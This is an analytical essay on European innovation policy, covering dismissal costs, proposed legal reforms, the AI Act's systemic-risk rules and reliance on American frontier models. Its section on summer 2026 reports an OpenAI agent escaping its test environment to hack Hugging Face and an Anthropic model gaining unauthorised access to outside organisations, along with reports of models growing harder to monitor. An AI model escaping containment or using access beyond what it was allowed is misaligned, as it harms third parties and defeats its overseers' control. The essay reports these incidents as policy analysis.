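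This doesn't refute Pieter's argument, because the $1 million is an arbitrary number. If the whole $15 million instead goes on wages over three years, seven months of pay comes to $2.9 million and 31 months to $12.9 million. The American company can still expect a profit of $2.7 million, but the German one can expect a loss of $5.3 million. Labour law therefore matters most for projects whose costs are mainly wages, such as software, and much less for those whose costs are mainly machines.

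Both versions assume that the two companies pay the same wages, which favours Pieter's conclusion. He reports that Google's layoffs in 2023 cost about $175,000 per person and that Audi paid just over €200,000 per person when it closed its Brussels factory. The difference would be far larger if measured in months of pay, because Google's staff earn much more. Lower wages for engineers therefore offset some of the cost of dismissing them.

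Employers face other constraints on layoffs besides severance. Pieter Garicano explains that a German employer making redundancies has to rank workers by age, length of service, family obligations and disability, and dismiss those with the weakest social claim first. Larger layoffs also require negotiations with the works council, which represents employees, and a "social plan" with further compensation. In France, a court can decide afterwards that the company was not in enough trouble to justify the dismissals. After one such ruling, the tyre maker Continental had to pay up to three years' salary to 680 workers.

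### How good the estimates are

Coatanlem and Coste (2025), in *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, examined about 250 restructuring plans that each involved more than 100 layoffs at a listed company. They took the number of layoffs from public databases and the cost from annual reports. The German chip maker Infineon, for example, set aside €140 million for 500 job cuts, or €280,000 per job. Its average salary was €67,000, so each job cut cost about 50 months of pay.

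After Coatanlem and Coste removed doubtful cases, their samples were small, with 18 plans in Germany, 15 in France, 12 in Spain and 22 in the US. The Spanish average (63 months in their paper, 62 in Pieter Garicano's essay) combines figures ranging from 2 months at the energy company Holaluz to 157 at Vodafone. It is raised by former monopolies and banks with strong unions, which are not the companies most likely to build a company like Google. Coatanlem and Coste admit that several estimates exceed what they have seen in business, and they call for company surveys to replace them.

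The low figures are also uncertain. Denmark's average of 3.3 months includes several companies that reported no restructuring costs, which the two researchers counted as zero. The American figure relies on an estimate of average pay that includes stock options, which makes each layoff look cheaper when its cost is measured in months of pay.

The gap would probably still be large with better data, but whether Pieter's project goes ahead depends on whether Germany's costs are four or eight times America's. The usual cost in American technology companies is only three to five months of pay, which would bring the ratio of German to American costs back to between six and ten.

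Pieter also cites economists who have studied how labour law affects innovation. Bartelsman, Gautier and De Wind found that countries where firing is expensive have smaller and less productive high-risk sectors. Cette and Lopez estimated that American-style employment law would raise research and development's share of spending by 54% in France and 33% in Germany. Coatanlem and Coste found that countries with higher restructuring costs spend less on technology and biotech research, but they compared only about ten countries, which makes it hard to separate the effect of labour law from other differences between countries such as Switzerland and Italy.

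### Do start-ups care?

A venture capitalist commenting on the Silicon Continent post thought its argument was right about large companies but not about investors like himself. Limited liability caps the loss when a start-up fails, and a venture fund makes its money from a few huge successes. Another reader added that a small German company owes a dismissed worker only about half a month's pay for each year of service.

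Coste agreed that restructuring costs do not change investors' appetite for risk, but argued that these costs lower the price at which investors can sell, because a large company will pay less for a European team that it may later have to dismiss. Pieter added that American companies are more willing to hire people to try out a new product, which gives start-ups more customers.

The effect on sale prices is plausible, but the figures in Pieter's essay do not establish it. American companies made 44% of start-up acquisitions in Europe between 2012 and 2016, even though European labour law would apply to the teams they bought. Coatanlem and Coste answer the objection better by pointing out that companies with more than 1,000 employees carry out over 80% of American technology research, so a law that discourages only large companies can still do a lot of damage.

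Pieter Garicano would rather Europe follow the Danish system, known as flexicurity, than copy American law. Danish employers can dismiss people almost at will, unemployment insurance replaces up to 90% of a worker's previous income for two years, and the state spends 2% of GDP on retraining and rehiring. Taxpayers and insurance funds therefore bear the cost of layoffs after a failed project, which elsewhere falls on the company.

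As a smaller step, he suggests letting workers above the 90th percentile of income, about $80,000 in Germany in 2022, opt out of employment protection. This would cover many engineers but leave factory workers' rights unchanged, so the Audi and Opel closures that Pieter describes would have cost nearly as much. He also recognises that a threshold would distort careers, because people could lose their job security if a pay rise took them above it.

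Dismissal rules are mostly national law, and adopting the Danish system would be expensive for national governments. If Pieter Garicano is right that labour law is the main cause, the EU could repeal the AI Act and rewrite the GDPR and still not produce a company like Tesla.

### Bradford's alternative

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on rules elsewhere, accepts that Europe is far behind. European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American ones for 73%. Bradford denies that digital regulation is the reason and attributes the gap to a fragmented digital market, weak capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and immigration policies that do too little to attract talent.

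Although Pieter Garicano criticises the AI Act, he agrees with Bradford that European law makes failure too expensive. She focuses on what happens to bankrupt founders, and he focuses on the cost of closing a division at a large company. In his Works in Progress essay, he sets aside high taxes, expensive housing and energy, and excessive procedure as explanations, because California has those problems too and still produced Tesla and Waymo. But that comparison doesn't rule out the causes Bradford identifies, since California also has deep capital markets, a single national market of over 300 million people, and a long record of attracting foreign engineers.

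They disagree most clearly about capital. Bradford treats its scarcity as a cause, while Pieter thinks investors stay away because returns are poor. He cites an estimate that European venture funds earned about five percentage points less a year than American ones, close to the four points that Coatanlem and Coste's calculation predicts. The match is some evidence for his view, but a fragmented market would also lower returns, because companies that succeed in one country would find it harder to expand into others.

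Comparing countries inside the EU is more informative, because they share the GDPR and the same fragmented market. Denmark, which has flexible labour law, ranks as the EU's top innovator on the Commission's measures, which fits Pieter Garicano's argument. But its Novo Nordisk is a drug company, and it has produced no technology company of Google's size. The Netherlands, where restructuring costs as much as in Germany, has ASML, and Germany has SAP. Flexible labour law therefore seems neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for producing a large technology company, although it probably helps.

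Bradford goes too far in the other direction when she writes that regulating technology "is not where the problem lies". Her four causes can explain why the largest technology firms developed in America, but they don't rule out that the GDPR has since harmed Europe.

### *The Constitution of Innovation*

Luis Garicano gave his fullest answer to fragmentation in a manifesto he published in November 2025 with Bengt Holmström, an economist at MIT, and Nicolas Petit. They cite an IMF analysis that found barriers inside the EU are equivalent to a 44% tariff on goods and a 110% tariff on services. Economists infer such numbers from how little countries trade with one another, so the estimates also reflect differences in language and taste that no law could remove.

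The three men propose six legal reforms in *The Constitution of Innovation*:

- The EU would stop using directives and pass regulations instead.
- New commercial courts would hear complaints about national trade barriers, in English, and decide within 180 days.
- Where the EU regulates the internal market, national and local rules on the same subject would cease to apply.
- Companies could choose a "28th regime", a European company law alongside the 27 national ones.
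- The EU would use existing institutions, such as the European Court of Human Rights, instead of building its own.
- Laws would expire after a set period unless evidence showed they were still needed, and Parliament and the Council would have to assess the costs of their own amendments.

The first reform would not change the GDPR or the AI Act, which are already regulations but still leave firms dealing with 27 sets of authorities. The courts look more useful. When a national rule shuts a company out of another country's market, the company currently has to complain to the Commission and wait, or sue in that country's courts, and many small firms will do neither.

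Expiry dates would address the newsletter's complaint that Brussels never repeals anything, but they are hard to reconcile with the authors' demand for "unwavering legal certainty", because companies would not know which rules would remain in force. Their proposed test, whether a market failure persists, is also poorly suited to the GDPR, which protects privacy as a fundamental right.

The 28th regime has advanced furthest. The authors warn that an earlier attempt, the European Company, attracted at most 5,000 of the EU's 23 million corporations because it was expensive to set up and its rules constantly referred to national law. The Commission proposed a new version called EU Inc. on 18 March 2026, according to Bruegel's *What the heck is a 28th Regime?*.

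In *About 'The Constitution of Innovation'*, Mantelero (2025) called the manifesto largely anecdotal and found its premises hard to connect to its conclusion. This criticism is fair for the historical passages, which move quickly from Europe's slowdown to Brussels's rules, but less fair for the proposals on courts and company law, which address specific obstacles.

The reforms barely address dismissal law, which Pieter considers the main cause. Luis and his co-authors call for "flexible labor rules" in their statement of principles, but none of their six proposals changes the law on dismissals. Their 28th regime would govern a company's internal affairs and leave it subject to the mandatory laws of each country where it operates. A company that chose it could incorporate online and raise money across Europe, but would probably still face German dismissal rules if it closed a failed project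 in Germany.

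## Frontier models: safety rules and dependence on American AI

Europe has few large technology firms, and American companies now make most of the frontier models (the most capable AI models) that Europeans use. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models therefore consists largely of safety rules for companies that Europe depends on, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the Act requires of model developers

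Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give information to the firms that build products on it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Pieter Garicano writes that the summary must be specific enough for copyright holders to recognise their work and withdraw it.

Heavier duties apply to models above the "systemic risk" threshold of 10^25 operations. A leading AI chip of 2023 could do at most about 10^15 operations a second. A thousand of them running at 40% of that speed would need more than nine months to reach the threshold. The Commission can also put a smaller model in this category because of what it can do.

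The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce its risks. It must also protect the model against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission. The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company can sign the code or meet the same obligations in another way.

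The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

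*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission still wanted more details from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pieter's doubts about whether regulators could find enough experts look reasonable here too.

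### A threshold that old models had already passed

Pieter Garicano pointed out in October 2024 that GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.1 had already reached 10^25 operations. The Act therefore treated a model that its developer had "safely released months ago" as a systemic risk.

Pieter Garicano is right that a fixed computing-power threshold becomes outdated. Developers use more computing power every year, so the threshold catches more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. But the Act allows for this, since the Commission can change the threshold and a developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. Months of safe use are weaker evidence than he suggests, because a model can become more dangerous after release when someone connects it to new tools.

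The cookie-machine argument hardly applies to this chapter, because a company that can keep a thousand advanced chips busy for most of a year is not a small business, and compliance is a small part of its spending.

Pieter Garicano also objects that the Act abandons its own principle of regulating uses, because it regulates general-purpose models "not on use, but on capabilities". The European Commission's *AI Act* page still describes the law as risk-based rules for "specific uses of AI", which doesn't fit the chapter on general-purpose models. But the inconsistency is a serious fault only if the dangers come from particular uses.

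The newsletter's September 2025 post, *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, blames the chapter on panic. Luis Garicano says in an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, that he wrote the post. He recalls a 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, signed by Elon Musk among others, that called for a six-month pause in AI development. He adds that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned the same year that AI might cause human extinction. Silicon Continent says lawmakers rushed the chapter through in this atmosphere, and that the result is hundreds of pages of non-binding guidelines, codes and templates that add ambiguity.

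Haste is a good explanation for bad drafting, but people in a panic can still be worried about something real.

### What the Garicanos say about catastrophic risk

Luis told Epoch AI that ChatGPT had set off an "existential risk pandemic" in which everybody thought AI would turn them into paperclips. His interviewer, Anson Ho, replied that the risks might be serious and that the systemic-risk rules applied only to a few very rich companies. Luis conceded most of this. He called the systemic-risk category "maybe a different story" from the rules he had been criticising, and said that existential risk issues in very large systems "do deserve additional scrutiny". He doesn't think anyone can slow the technology down, because China would continue if the United States stopped.

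Luis therefore accepts extra checks on the largest models, though he dislikes how the EU came to write them. Pieter does not discuss catastrophic risk in his post on the AI Act or in his 2026 essay on Europe and frontier models.

### The safety case and the summer of 2026

Defenders of the chapter think some dangers come from what a model can do, whatever its developer sells it for. The same model can mark essays, write software and break into computers. A list of regulated uses covers the essay marking, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who won't register as a deployer.

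Several civil-society groups made this case to EU leaders in November 2026, in an open letter that researchers including Stuart Russell joined. As Uuk summarises it, they argued that the latest models, above all Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous abilities to carry out cyberattacks. Systems had also attacked European computers after their developers lost control of them. The signatories want the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market, and to check developers' claims instead of relying on what they declare. (Uuk's newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 pause letter.)

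*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, which a group of economists, lawyers and computer scientists published in September 2026, adds biological attacks to the list of threats. Correcting mistakes afterwards, as a school can by dropping a bad AI tutor, looks least adequate for this threat because no regulator can recall a pathogen once it has been released.

In the speech where he called for a pause, Draghi proposed that regulators instead judge models after the event, by their "real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks". He was talking mainly about high-risk systems, so applying his words to frontier models stretches them somewhat. But this standard is a natural alternative to the safety chapter, and events in 2026 tested it.

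That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. Both companies volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and formally requested more.

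Draghi's standard does fairly well on one reading, because the incidents demonstrated a risk while doing modest harm, and regulators can now respond to real events rather than hypothetical ones. But the risk they demonstrated was reckless hacking, which is far less severe than human extinction.

But the models did this during tests, before anyone had put them to use, so a regulator who watched only products on the market would have missed it. The public also learned of the incidents largely because the companies disclosed them. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes the MEP Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face hack from "a company blog post". A system that responds only to demonstrated risks needs someone to report them, which is why the Act includes a duty to report incidents.

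Draghi's standard also depends heavily on what counts as a demonstration. If a dangerous result in a controlled test is enough, the standard requires roughly the same evaluations as the Act already does. If only actual harm counts, the standard can work for hacking, where small incidents will probably come before large ones, but not for biological weapons, because the first incident might be catastrophic.

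The incidents are awkward for the Act's defenders too, because its duties had applied for about a year and didn't prevent the break-ins. The Act may not even cover them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape from a test, and lawyers dispute that it does, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, and it isn't obvious whether an accidental escape counts as real-world testing. If it doesn't, the chapter on dangerous capabilities doesn't cover the period when developers first discover those capabilities.

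### "Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe"

On 12 June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model. According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the Trump administration used export-control powers to settle a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity. The ban didn't last, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable for general use. But European companies had learned that a foreign government could cut off a tool they relied on.

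Silicon Continent's archive lists a June 2025 post by Pieter titled *Should everyone get an AI industry?* Two days after the cut, Garicano and Simon Grimm, Pieter's colleague at Works in Progress, argued in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* (2026) that Europe should keep adopting American models and not pay for a rival.

They thought Europe had read too much into the ban. Early reporting suggested that the administration wanted to shut the model down for everyone, including Americans, and that export controls were the easiest way to do it. They also compared AI with earlier software. Google made a lot of money over twenty years, but Europeans got Maps, Gmail and Search. Countries have caught up by importing technology, as South Korea and Taiwan did, while Mexico, Argentina and Brazil lost decades trying to replace imports with their own products.

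Their evidence against a European champion is mostly about money:

- Meta will spend $125 billion on chips this year, more than Germany spends on defence, and has offered researchers over $100 million each. It is still failing to catch up.
- Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known model developer, reported revenue earlier this year of less than 1% of what Anthropic earns now.
- France and Germany set out to build a European Google in 2005, under the name Quaero. They fell out, Germany started its own project, Theseus, and both had ended by 2013.

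The Meta example is the most persuasive, because few European governments could spend more than Meta or pay better. Quaero shows how badly a Franco-German project can go, but Airbus was also Franco-German, and it succeeded. Mistral's revenue matters because Garicano and Grimm think small differences in model quality decide who wins a lawsuit or a trade, so customers pay for the best model and the runner-up earns almost nothing.

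They also claim that the US government is less likely to restrict exports to a large customer, and point out that Nvidia lobbies for permission to sell chips to China. But Nvidia has to lobby because the government restricted sales to that huge market anyway, which partly weakens their claim.

Garicano and Grimm prefer to leave the response to national governments, which control energy, taxes, planning and labour markets. They suggest that the Netherlands could relax the planning laws that slow the expansion of ASML, whose machines make the most advanced chips, and that Germany could restart its nuclear plants. They doubt that the EU should negotiate with Washington as a bloc, since eastern members that depend on American troops might concede.

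### Europe 2031 and the 15% target

The day before the access cut, a group of AI researchers published *Europe 2031*, a fictional account of how Europe becomes irrelevant over the next five years. In the scenario, computing power grows so scarce that by 2029 the US rations frontier AI by country and puts most of Europe in the second tier. American companies buy up struggling European carmakers, and by 2031 the US government is trying to seize ASML.

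The authors agree with Garicano and Grimm more than the tone suggests. They concede that Europe probably can't compete in large language models, and they recommend the Danish labour system that Pieter Garicano favours. They also think a duty to buy European AI would backfire. In their story, organisations that switched to weaker European providers are the ones that pay ransoms when hackers get hold of a powerful open model.

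The disagreement is about bargaining power. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and America about 80%, so Europe has little leverage if it loses access to frontier models. Europe 2031 proposes building tens of gigawatts of data centres in Europe with American companies, but under European jurisdiction, in return for guaranteed access. Its *Compute Forecast* argues that a company or country would "definitely think twice" about cutting off a continent with half the world's capacity.

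*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* set a target of 15% of world computing capacity by 2030. Its contributors include the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*. They expect the wealth and influence that AI creates to concentrate outside Europe by default, and they want willing states to use ASML as leverage. By 30 November, the Commission had included the target in its plan for industrial AI, as Cuomo (2026) reported in *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030*.

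If the world's capacity grows tenfold by 2030, Europe will need thirty times its current capacity to triple its share. Garicano and Grimm interviewed several European data-centre operators, who all said that nobody would build at scale without subsidies. American companies also fear that the EU will tax or fine them once they have invested.

15% is also far from half. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron objects that data centres full of American chips and models would deepen Europe's dependence, because American law applies to American systems wherever they run. Guaranteed access would then depend on Washington keeping its promise. But a data centre in Spain can run any model, including an open one, and Europe will need somewhere to run AI whoever makes it.

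*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* doesn't really answer Garicano and Grimm on adoption. It explicitly leaves out how best to support the spread of AI, which is the issue the two writers care about most.

### How fast the leaders pull away

Garicano and Grimm admit that their case against a European model depends on increasing returns. A lab with the best model can use it, and the money it earns, to build a better one, so everyone else falls further behind. In June 2026 they thought this was happening, because Google DeepMind had lost ground to Anthropic and OpenAI over the previous year. But they add that Google sells Anthropic millions of chips it could have used itself, which suggests that Google is less convinced. If progress slowed, European companies could catch up.

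This assumption makes their advice riskier. If the leaders keep pulling away, building a European rival is hopeless, but losing access to American models does far more damage. Relying on American AI is safest when the gap is small and a company that loses Fable can switch to a model almost as good.

The argument in *Europe 2031* also depends on a large gap between the newest models and older ones. frederike, in *europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, lists its premises: AI transforms the economy within years, there is no cheap route to the frontier, and others can revoke Europe's access. If last year's model is good enough for most work, as Caudron believes, rationing the newest one is not much of a threat.

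Some people acknowledge a large gap but still want to compete. According to Reed, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank, estimates that frontier models would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, or about $125 billion a year. Garicano and Grimm say Meta is spending that much annually without success.

Luis Garicano assumes the opposite of Pieter. A month before "Nineteen thoughts", he and Saa-Requejo argued in *Three theses on AI value capture* that customers can change models so easily that the labs will struggle to keep their profits. They proposed that middle powers jointly fund an open model "one or two tiers behind the frontier", as insurance against rationing and to keep prices down. The model wouldn't need to earn anything, so Mistral's low revenue doesn't rule it out, but taxpayers would have to keep funding it. A reader who had co-written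 an earlier proposal for a European AI laboratory replied that open Chinese models were falling further behind.

The evidence on the size of the gap is mixed. Garicano and Saa-Requejo reproduce a chart of data from the testing company Artificial Analysis in which the leading models remain close together. The reader pointed to an American government evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and suspected that Chinese developers overstate their results. Both could be right, because the leading labs can stay level with one another while open models fall behind. Competition would then still hold down prices at the frontier, but a publicly funded model would have to improve faster to be useful as insurance.
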